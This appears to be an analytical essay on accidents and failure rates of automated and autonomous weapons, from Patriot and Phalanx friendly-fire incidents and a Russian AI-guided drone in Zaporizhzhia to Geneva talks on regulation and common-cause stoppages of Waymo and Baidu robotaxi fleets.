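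In June 1996, during an exercise near Hawaii, an American A-6 Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri. The destroyer's Phalanx gun locked onto the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given permission to fire while the A-6 was still within the gun's range. In October 1989, a Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone, kept firing at it as it fell, and also hit the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer.

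In all three accidents the gun worked much as its designers intended. It measures an object's position and movement, and a cloud of chaff, a tow plane or a falling wreck can meet its criteria. It has no information about what lies behind the target, so the crew has to account for that by choosing when to enable the gun and in which directions it may fire.

The accident at Lohatla, South Africa, was probably of a different kind. On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun with two 35 mm barrels swung round during a live-fire exercise and fired into the neighbouring gun positions, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. A computer could aim the gun, and the first news stories suggested that a software fault had made it fire. Because of those stories, the gun came to be included in lists of robots that have killed people.

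South Africa's defence ministry later blamed a mechanical failure, in which a small pin had sheared and let the gun swing. Other explanations at the time included poor maintenance, human error and a design weakness that the manufacturer should have fixed. None has been proved conclusively, but the software theory has the least evidence. If the ministry was right, the accident had nothing to do with autonomy. A gun that powerful needed a physical stop to keep it from turning towards the soldiers lined up beside it, whether a person or a computer was aiming.

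### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

Cheap cameras and computers now let small drones recognise targets by their appearance. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, apparently while attacking a target that its software had selected.

The main account comes from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The software was probably meant to find the station's propane tanks once the drones arrived. One drone failed to clear a building, hit its wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48 died.

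Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) draws most of its evidence from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators. The drone is a Molniya, and its computer is a Jetson Orin, a small board that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells to students and developers for a few hundred dollars.

| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What it supports |
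|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator | Ukrainian investigators | Nobody was steering by radio |
| The group of about six transmitted no radio signals | Ukrainian investigators | Nobody was steering by radio |
| Two other drones, largely intact, contained a Jetson Orin | Reporters who photographed them; Nvidia, which confirmed the product | Russia had fitted such drones with a computer that can run image recognition |
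| An unencrypted module held pictures of the terrain and code for recognising certain objects | Ukrainian investigators | The drone could navigate without a pilot and had software to pick out targets |

The last step, that the software chose the propane tanks on 6 July, is an inference from this evidence. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas do not prove it, because a drone without an antenna could fly to preset coordinates without being able to choose a target. The code on the module is therefore the most important evidence, but outsiders have only Ukraine's account of what it contains. The two drones that reporters saw had come down in earlier attacks, and Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Nobody has published a log of what that drone's camera recorded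 or what its software selected.

Ukraine has an obvious interest in publicising such a weapon, though that doesn't make its account false. Russia had a good reason to build one, because jamming along the front defeats many drones that depend on a radio link. The investigators' separate findings are also consistent with one another. The number of news stories isn't corroboration, since nearly all of them retell the same investigation.

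Several retellings also state claims with more certainty than the original experts did. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports her statement without conditions, while Rzeczpospolita reports that it would be true if the findings are confirmed.

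If the account is right, at least two things went wrong for the people at the wall. The drone malfunctioned and failed to get past a building, a navigation error that a much simpler weapon could also make. Nothing suggests that the software misidentified the building or the people as propane tanks. The operators had also chosen to send an explosive drone into a city to look for fuel tanks, and according to local officials, petrol stations were among the regular targets of these tests. A drone that worked perfectly might have set off a propane explosion at the same place, perhaps with more victims.

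### Earlier reports from Bakhmut and Libya

Autonomous drones may have killed soldiers in 2024. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a test that year in which ten Ukrainian drones flew into a field near Bakhmut, found targets using AI and killed at least two combatants. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." He has a commercial interest in the claim, and no independent examination of the site or the drones appears to be public.

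The maker says this weapon did not fail, but his description leaves it unclear how anyone would have known if it had. A system that attacks every person it recognises in an area will also attack a medic, or a soldier trying to surrender, unless its designers have found a way for it to distinguish them from legitimate targets. The claim that everything in the area would be dead suggests that the designers relied on only legitimate targets being there.

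The evidence from Libya is older and even weaker. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts described how forces of the Tripoli government had hunted retreating fighters the year before with drones and other weapons, including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It established that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but did not say that one had killed anyone or that its users had switched on any autonomous mode. Many news stories nevertheless reported this as the first killing by an autonomous robot. The manufacturer said that an operator always selected the target.

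### Three aircraft over Kuwait

Early accounts can also be wrong about which weapon fired. Three US F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first statement from the US command for the region, said Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake. Kuwait has Patriot batteries and was under attack from missiles and drones, so the crashes seemed likely to be a larger repeat of the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003.

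Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The newspaper had three sources who knew the investigation's early findings, but Reuters could not confirm the story, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Damage seen in a video of one falling jet had already suggested that a missile from another aircraft hit it. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* describes footage that emerged on 6 March and appeared to show a Kuwaiti F/A-18 hitting an F-15E at close range.

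The footage covers only one of the three aircraft. Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026) reports that investigators were also examining whether ground-based systems had played a part, and no final result appears to be public. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still attributes the losses to friendly fire without naming a weapon. A human pilot is the most likely explanation, but nobody has officially confirmed it.

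Anyone who logged the incident on the first day might have wrongly added three aircraft to the Patriot's record, more than it shot down by mistake in 2003. The error would have been hard to notice later, because the US command announced the shootdown in an official release, while the corrections came from unnamed sources. The first statement may even have been literally true, since "air defences" normally suggests missiles on the ground but can also include a fighter pilot guarding Kuwaiti airspace.

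### Why these accidents happen

Scholars of military accidents mostly use one of two theories, and Ding proposes a third. The oldest is the theory of normal accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s. It concerns systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control. An organisation can't fully have both, so according to the theory occasional accidents are inevitable. In 1979, for example, US warning computers reported a major Soviet attack after training data entered the system at the same moment as a brief circuit failure.

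The second theory, of high-reliability organisations, grew out of studies of groups that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as the crews of American nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. These groups defer to whoever knows most about a problem, whatever their rank. They study small failures before large ones occur, and they can move decisions up or down the hierarchy as needed. The theory holds that a well-run organisation can keep even a complex and tightly coupled weapon reasonably safe.

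Ding argues that both theories start too late, after the weapon has entered service. American armed forces usually buy software through a "waterfall" process, in which officials write the requirements, contractors design and build the software, and soldiers try it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. The process causes accidents because soldiers get screens and controls that are easy to misread, developers never learn how soldiers will use the system, and faults found in testing go unfixed. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the Army had already paid for it and fielded it anyway.

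The 2003 loss of the F/A-18 can illustrate all three theories. Radar interference, an ambiguous order, automatic mode and an aircraft in the wrong place combined within moments, as in a normal accident. The Army had cut training and ignored warnings, which a high-reliability organisation would not have done. The designers had borrowed an automatic mode from a nuclear missile shield and left operators few ways to influence it once it was switched on.

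An accident that fits every theory does little to decide between them, but Hawley's history of Patriot helps somewhat. The Army had good advice during development, and in 1984 it told crews to avoid automatic mode. It abandoned that caution after 1991, when the weapon was already in service, so the way the Army bought its software can't be the whole explanation. The long series of warnings also suggests that the shootdowns were foreseeable, although a supporter of normal accidents theory would reply that nobody could have predicted which combination of faults would come next.

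Ding's account is strongest on Dhahran, where developers had misjudged how crews would use the computer. Ding predicts that closer contact between programmers and soldiers should reduce accidents, and cites software for the 2021 airlift from Kabul, which an Air Force team called Kessel Run kept revising as it learned from users. This is only one success, compared with three accidents, and it was in air-traffic planning, so it can't show how much the same method would help with a weapon.

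The choice between the theories affects what an armed force should do. Someone who believes in normal accidents would slow the system down, or not field it where friendly aircraft fly. Someone who believes in high reliability would spend the money on crews, and Ding would involve those crews before the contractor writes the code. An armed force could combine these remedies, but they all assume that it wants to avoid hitting the wrong people and investigates when it hits them.

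### Whether autonomy reduces error

The best argument for autonomy starts from how badly people do the same job. The crew of the Vincennes was wrong even though the ship's computer had the right data. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots saw two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in clear weather, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. If the reports are right, the Kuwaiti pilot made the same mistake three times. Software doesn't panic, want revenge or have a life to protect, so it could in principle hold fire until it had identified a target properly. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued on these grounds that autonomous weapons might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

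Software that holds a target the operator has already chosen should also reduce misses when jamming cuts the radio link. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, claims that its guidance module raises hit rates two to five times, according to Hindustan Times. This is a sales claim, but some improvement is plausible. A higher hit rate means only that the drone hits what the operator picked more often, including targets picked wrongly.

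The case against autonomous weapons begins with the Patriot missile system, whose software Hawley calls "brittle", meaning that it copes poorly with unusual or ambiguous situations, when identification matters most. A person who sees a missile warning can consider whether an enemy missile is plausible at that place and time. Image recognition has a similar weakness. A classifier labels a propane tank the same way whether the petrol station around it is deserted or full of people. To take those people into account, the software would also have to recognise people and have instructions to hold fire near them.

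Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects more broadly that machine-learning systems adapt as they operate and can behave in ways their designers did not foresee. This may become important, but it doesn't describe the Zaporizhzhia drone well. A Ukrainian specialist quoted by Rzeczpospolita considered the drone a preprogrammed tool that had learned to follow certain objects in simulation before it flew. Its operators still couldn't predict the situation it would meet on arrival.

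His point about evidence is stronger. If a drone loses contact before it selects a target and then blows itself up, nobody may ever find out what its sensors detected. Its users then can't tell a correct attack from a mistaken one. A software error could recur for months without anyone correcting it, whereas robotaxi companies can fix their cars largely because the logs survive a crash.

A fair assessment would compare autonomous weapons with the people they replace. A human operator with live video might have seen the civilians at Zaporizhzhia and turned away. But UN investigators have found that Russian operators around Kherson used piloted drones to attack civilians deliberately, and human control offers no protection when the operator intends such an attack. For armed forces that do try to spare civilians, whether software is better than a person probably depends on the task. The evidence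 for letting software steer towards a chosen target is fairly good, while the evidence for letting it choose the target consists of vendors' claims and a few disputed attacks.

Ukraine's practice roughly follows this division. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian forces have made much progress with partial autonomy, but that people remain critical to decisions about whom to attack. A former defence minister has said, however, that Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select targets on their own.

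The usual compromise is to keep a human on the loop. Hawley doubts that this works reliably, because people are bad at staying alert for hours and then understanding a new situation in seconds. In his view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The standby order of March 2003 was meant to add this kind of human check, but it failed ten days after the loss of the Tornado.

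## Why failure rates for autonomous weapons are so poorly known

No armed force publishes a failure rate for its autonomous weapons, and the public record of incidents is too sparse to calculate one. Calculating a rate requires the number of engagements, the number that went wrong, and an agreed way to tell which engagements the weapon carried out by itself. Data on the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 come closest to meeting all three requirements, but they still give a failure rate of either 18% or 0.005%, depending on the denominator.

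### What a rate would need

A count of engagements leaves out the hours when a weapon was armed but didn't fire, though the engagements themselves look easy to count because each one uses up ammunition. The number of fully autonomous attacks is probably still small. Activists told AP that drones had already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but that there had been no widespread rollout (*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

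Counting wrong engagements requires finding out what each target was at the moment of the strike. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. An investigator who reaches the wreck a week later may not be able to tell whether the bus was carrying soldiers when the weapon hit it. Counts differ widely even when people choose the targets and aircraft film the strikes. The US-led coalition against Islamic State acknowledged killing about 1,400 civilians in Iraq and Syria, while Airwars, a monitoring group in London, estimated at least 8,000.

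How autonomously a weapon acted can remain in dispute after several investigations. In Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, nobody approved the shot that hit the F/A-18. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, according to which an operator did approve it, "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Whether the pilot belongs on a list of people killed by weapons firing on their own therefore depends on which account is used.

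The definition the UN expert group adopted in September 2026 doesn't solve this problem. It covers any combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention, EJIL: Talk! reports. The group's chair told delegates that what a system can do matters, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a UN transcript. A gun with an automatic mode therefore seems to qualify even when its crew approves every shot.

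Suppose a navy's guns fire 1,000 times in a war, 950 times with a sailor's approval and 50 times in automatic mode. Five of the automatic shots hit the wrong target, and none of the approved shots do. The navy could truthfully publish a failure rate of 0.5%, counting all shots by guns capable of autonomy, or 10%, counting only the shots they fired autonomously.

Failures are even harder to count when weapons are networked. One sensor may detect a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire. EJIL: Talk! points out that this combination can change from one strike to the next, so it may not be possible to list a weapon's components in advance. An incident record would have to name every component involved to be of much use.

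### Why nobody has the figures

Armed forces have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing the number of engagements would reveal how many munitions a country has and how it uses them. Publishing a list of wrong targets would be more dangerous, because an enemy could use it to build decoys that the software would mistake for tanks. Secrecy also spares commanders embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind a particular refusal to publish.

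An attack drone that explodes destroys much of the evidence, and if it has no radio link, the operator gets no video either. The drones that investigators recover intact are mostly ones that crashed or didn't explode. These drones can show what hardware and software a weapon carried, but they are a biased sample for estimating how often it works.

Warring sides and manufacturers also have reasons to mislead. An attacker can blame software for a strike that its officers ordered, or claim human control over a strike that nobody supervised. The side under attack may describe a piloted drone as autonomous because that attracts more attention. Manufacturers advertise autonomy that their customers never switch on. Some of these claims overstate the role of autonomy and others understate it, so no single correction factor can fix the record.

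Autonomous weapons have no equivalent of the Standing General Order, which requires US carmakers to report crashes. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons. States must investigate possible war crimes, but they don't have to publish a count of mistakes. A 2017 US law requires the Pentagon to report each year on civilians killed in its operations. Those reports have given dates and places, but they don't sort deaths by whether a person or software chose the target.

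Tests can't establish how often an autonomous weapon will fail in battle. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research quoted by Brookings, argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the limited data engineers use to build and test a system. A weapon might pick the right target in 990 of 1,000 trials on a range but do much worse in smoke, among burnt-out vehicles, or against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

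### Crashed drones

The best military statistics on drones cover accidents to the aircraft, which the Pentagon calls mishaps and sorts by cost and injury. The thresholds below date from late 2019.

| Class | Damage | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft (smaller drones excepted) | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital |
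| C | $60,000 to $600,000 | Injury or illness that costs time off work |

A mishap rate is usually the number of Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. *When Drones Fall from the Sky*, Craig Whitlock's 2014 investigation for the Washington Post, reported a rate of 13.7 for the first dozen years of the Predator, an armed drone the US Air Force has since retired. From 2009 on, its rate was lower, at 4.79. The Reaper, its larger successor, had a rate of 3.17 over those later years, compared with 1.96 for the F-16 fighter and 1.47 for the F-15. These figures are more than a decade old, and the Reaper has since gained automatic take-off and landing, so its current rate may be quite different.

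Mishap rates for Predators and Reapers are the only military figures in this section with both a fixed definition and logged flight hours. But crews fly these aircraft by remote control and choose what to attack, so the rates don't measure failures of autonomous targeting. They also exclude losses to enemy fire, such as the Reapers that Houthi forces have shot down over Yemen.

Mishap rates also leave out attacks on the wrong people. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the people watching the video feed mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. The Pentagon admitted the error, but the strike did not count towards the mishap rate because it damaged no American aircraft.

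### Bombs that look for vehicles

The CBU-105, an American bomb, is a closer match because its warheads detect vehicles by themselves. It releases ten canisters, each of which throws out four disc-shaped warheads called Skeets. A Skeet scans the ground with infrared and laser sensors as it spins, and fires a slug of metal at anything that resembles a vehicle. If it finds nothing, it is meant to destroy itself.

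Crews generally drop the bomb on vehicles they have already found, so it is debatable whether the bomb or the crew selects the target. In September 2026 the chair of the Geneva talks distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a category of targets within which the system chooses. By that distinction, the same bomb might not count as autonomous when dropped over a known column of tanks, but might count as autonomous over a road where the crew only expected to find tanks.

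The manufacturer, Textron, claimed that fewer than 1% of the warheads would remain unexploded. After a Saudi-led coalition used the bombs in Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch researchers documented canisters lying on the ground with the warheads, called Skeets, still attached. A canister with all four still attached means that four of the bomb's 40 warheads failed, or 10%. At a true failure rate of 1%, ten bombs would produce four duds on average.

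One such canister doesn't disprove Textron's claim, because its four warheads probably failed together for a single reason. Several such canisters would be hard to reconcile with the claim unless the coalition had dropped a great many bombs. The researchers didn't know how many bombs were dropped, and people tend to report the warheads still lying in their fields rather than those that exploded, so the findings cast doubt on the 1% figure but don't provide a better one.

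A munition can fail far more often in war than in tests. Tests of Israel's M85 bomblet, an older munition with a self-destruct mechanism but no target sensor, had put its failure rate at about 1%. In *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined what the bomblets left behind in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war and estimated a rate of about 10%.

All of these figures are dud rates. They matter to a farmer who returns to a field after the fighting, but they don't measure whether a weapon hit the right target. If a Skeet detects the warm engine of a school bus and destroys the bus, a dud rate counts that as a success.

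### An Israeli attack drone

On 25 September 2026 an Israeli attack drone landed inside a military outpost in northern Gaza and exploded, killing two soldiers operating it. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures* cites a report by the Israeli broadcaster N12 that this type, the Atalef, had failed to detonate at least seven times before. In three other incidents in 2025, drones exploded while soldiers examined them.

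Engineers in the army's Yahalom unit had already told soldiers not to approach or move a fallen Atalef and to call bomb disposal teams instead. After the deaths, the military grounded all its attack drones for 48 hours and appointed a team to investigate. Commanders evidently saw a pattern. The army has used the Atalef since the start of the war but has not said how often, so outsiders can't judge how unusual that pattern was. The reported incidents, at least 11, would be 2.2% of launches if the army had launched 500 of these drones and 0.022% if it had launched 50,000.

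The count is probably also incomplete, because soldiers will notice a dud that lands beside them but not one that disappears into a collapsed building. The newspaper's account doesn't suggest that the Atalef chooses its own targets, so these incidents are evidence about fuzes and handling. They would belong in a record of autonomous weapons only if it also covered piloted ones.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

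The most quoted figures on machine guidance come from Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study of Ukrainian autonomy reports that guidance software raises the share of small attack drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that units would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a unit would need an average of 6.7 drones per hit at a 15% hit rate and 1.3 at 75%.

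Watling and Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, start from a different baseline. They estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, which implies a hit rate of at most 20–40%. Depending on which figures are combined, the estimated improvement from guidance ranges from less than double to eightfold. Some of the difference may come from what people count. A unit that leaves out drones lost to jamming on the way will report a much better result than one that counts every launch.

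A miss is a failure for the unit that launched the drone, but most misses probably end in a field or a tree and hurt nobody. The drone at Zaporizhzhia was an exception, because it hit a wall near sheltering civilians. In a hit rate, it counts the same as any other miss, and a hit on a wrongly chosen target counts as a success.

A hit rate alone doesn't show how many wrong targets are hit. Suppose operators pick the wrong target 2% of the time and launch 1,000 drones. With a hit rate of 15%, the drones make 150 hits, 3 of them on wrong targets. With a hit rate of 75%, they make 750 hits, 15 of them on wrong targets. The drones hit five times as many wrong targets even though the operators' judgement is no worse. The share of hits on wrong targets stays at 2%, so the total rises fivefold only if units keep launching as many drones as before.

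### The Patriot calculation

Patriot's record in 2003 is unusual because investigators published both its mistakes and the figures needed to calculate a failure rate. Brookings takes its figures from a 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. In the first 30 days of the war, allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft), and Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks. The board found that the batteries engaged all nine. They also fired at the Tornado and the F/A-18, for a total of 11 engagements.

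2 ÷ 11 = 0.18, or 18%

2 ÷ 41,000 = 0.00005, or about 0.005%

The rate per engagement is about 3,700 times the rate per sortie. Both are also very uncertain because there were only two events. The exact 95% interval runs from 2.3% to 52% for engagements, and from roughly 0.6 to 18 per 100,000 for sorties. The table adds two other denominators. One is based on the assumption that a tenth of the sorties passed near a battery, and the other on a deployment of about 60 batteries.

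| Denominator | Amount | Rate of mistaken shootdowns | Who would need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 11 | 1 in 5.5 | A crew deciding whether to trust a missile warning |
| All allied sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | A planner estimating losses for the whole campaign |
| Sorties near a battery, if a tenth | 4,100 | 1 in 2,050 | A pilot whose route passes the batteries |
| Battery-hours | At most 43,200 | At least 1 per 21,600 hours | A commander deciding how long to leave batteries armed |

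The engagement rate depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 2 in 92, or 2.2%, even though the danger to a friendly pilot would have been the same. The sortie rate falls with every extra mission over parts of Iraq far from any Patriot battery, which makes the system look safer.

In one of the three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot that the Pentagon examined, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. Including that incident would give a rate of 3 in 12, or 25%, but it should be left out because the battery fired nothing. Calculating a rate for automatic mode alone would require knowing which of the 11 engagements took place in that mode, and the accounts disagree even about the F/A-18.

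None of these rates applies easily to Patriot today. The US Army manual that Brookings cites allows crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but they can engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically, and usually do. The computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so the rule for aircraft would not by itself have protected it.

### What states agreed in Geneva

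Governments could create the missing reporting duty. On 21 November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. A group of government experts will draft the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Seven countries had proposed starting treaty negotiations at once, but the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision, AP reports.

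In September, the experts adopted a set of elements to build on. A draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have required states to have internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that might violate humanitarian law. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the final session, records the argument over this requirement. The chair said it covered only a state's own use of the weapons, but Russia still wanted to delete it as interference in states' internal affairs. Pakistan replied that the requirement left each state free to decide how to investigate.

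Pakistan also argued that nobody can investigate a strike effectively unless the weapon's behaviour is traceable and explainable afterwards. Russia objected that these terms were unclear, and Human Rights Watch says the group removed them, among others. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair says the adopted elements include measures on "responsibility and accountability", and Austria complains that important paragraphs disappeared. Neither statement shows whether the paragraph on incidents was kept.

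Even the December wording would have done little to establish a failure rate. It covered only internal reports, which a state could keep secret, of incidents that might break the law. Mistakenly shooting down an ally's aircraft is not normally a war crime, so the wording might not have covered either Patriot case. It also included no provision for counting engagements. Turkey stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations and should not require states to share source code or training data.

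The same convention's 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war is a more useful precedent. It requires parties to record, as far as practicable, the explosive weapons they use, and to share the information after the fighting so that others can clear the duds. A similar rule for autonomous weapons that also required parties to record the mode in which each one fired would at least provide the denominator for a failure rate, though perhaps not until years after the war.

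## When many machines fail at once

A rate per mile is the same whether a hundred robotaxis stop on a hundred different days or all on one evening. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. According to FintecDaily (2026), a Chinese financial news site, Baidu's cars have driven more than 240 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel. 100 stoppages over that distance is about 0.7 per million miles, which sounds harmless. Police reported no injuries, so the stoppages didn't change Baidu's injury rate.

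The harm from simultaneous failures can also grow faster than their number. Drivers can steer round one stopped taxi, and its operator can send somebody to fetch it. If a hundred taxis stop at once, the operator has to fetch them all, and they may block the roads the recovery crews need.

### The common-cause model

Engineers who assess nuclear plants use a simple formula for this risk, the beta-factor model. Each of n machines fails with probability p over some period. A share β of those failures comes from a cause that hits every machine at once, and the rest are independent. The probability that all n machines fail is then approximately:

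P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

Suppose each of ten machines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and 5% of failures have a shared cause that disables all ten. The chance that all ten fail that day from a shared cause is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The chance that all ten fail independently is about 6 × 10^−31, which is small enough to ignore.

| | All failures independent | 5% from a shared cause |
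|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability that all ten fail on one day | 10^−30 | 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 |

The failure rate per machine is the same in both columns, so measuring it alone would not distinguish them. All ten machines would practically never fail together if their failures were independent, but they would do so about once every 55 years with the shared cause. A fleet of a thousand with the same shared cause would stop completely as often as a fleet of ten.

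The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause hits every machine, which real ones seldom do. It is also hard to choose a value for β, the share of failures that have a shared cause. Engineers commonly assume between about 1% and 10% for duplicate safety equipment, but identical software can push β far higher. If a fault appears only under one condition and every car meets that condition at the same time, β for that fault is close to 100%.

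Estimates of how often shared failures happen should also be based on how long the shared system has run, not on how many miles the cars have driven. A thousand cars driving for one day provide a thousand car-days of evidence about flat tyres, but only one day of evidence about the server they all depend on. By the rule of three, if an operator has gone three years without a server failure, the true rate could still be as high as one a year, however many cars the operator runs.

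### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. When the software has low confidence that the car may proceed, the car sends a request for confirmation to remote assistance and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi rides. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars coped for about five hours. At 3 p.m. Waymo started recalling some cars because the power cut had reached its own facilities. At around 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and began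 parking cars or calling them back.

At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars.

Some reports soon mistook the 1,593 stoppages for a count of cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) repeated the number. That would be nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* correctly reported nearly 1,600 stoppages, an average of about 1.9 per car.

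Even the correct figure overstates the effect of the dark signals, because it includes cars held up by ordinary traffic and by the gridlock. Subtracting a normal Saturday's stops would help, but Waymo, which released the December figure voluntarily, treats its routine stoppage data as confidential.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so most crossings went well. The trouble came from the queue for remote help, and an engineer examining any single car would have found nothing wrong with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 remote staff each need 30 seconds per request, and so answer 40 a minute together. At 30 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 50 a minute, an increase of only two-thirds, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour about 300 cars are waiting, and the last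 of them will wait seven and a half minutes.

KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Waymo told city supervisors that it could add more operators as demand required, but declined to say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

The backlog also affected the city's emergency services. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. SFCTA says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. It counted at least 63 manual retrievals, two of them by first responders. A 2024 state law required operators to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026.

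Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut and the number of dead signals. This is plausible, since the city had told residents to stay at home. But it doesn't excuse the backlog, because many cars will send the same query during a large power cut. Koopman, quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, called it an "operational management failure", meaning that the company mishandled the surge even if its driving software was sound.

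Waymo's remedy has two main parts. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they ask less often. Both should help if December's events recur, but marking a region only works if the message reaches the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the December power cut also knocked out mobile networks.

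An earthquake could knock out traffic signals and communication networks and block roads, all at the same time. In *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report published by Cyprus Mail, Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

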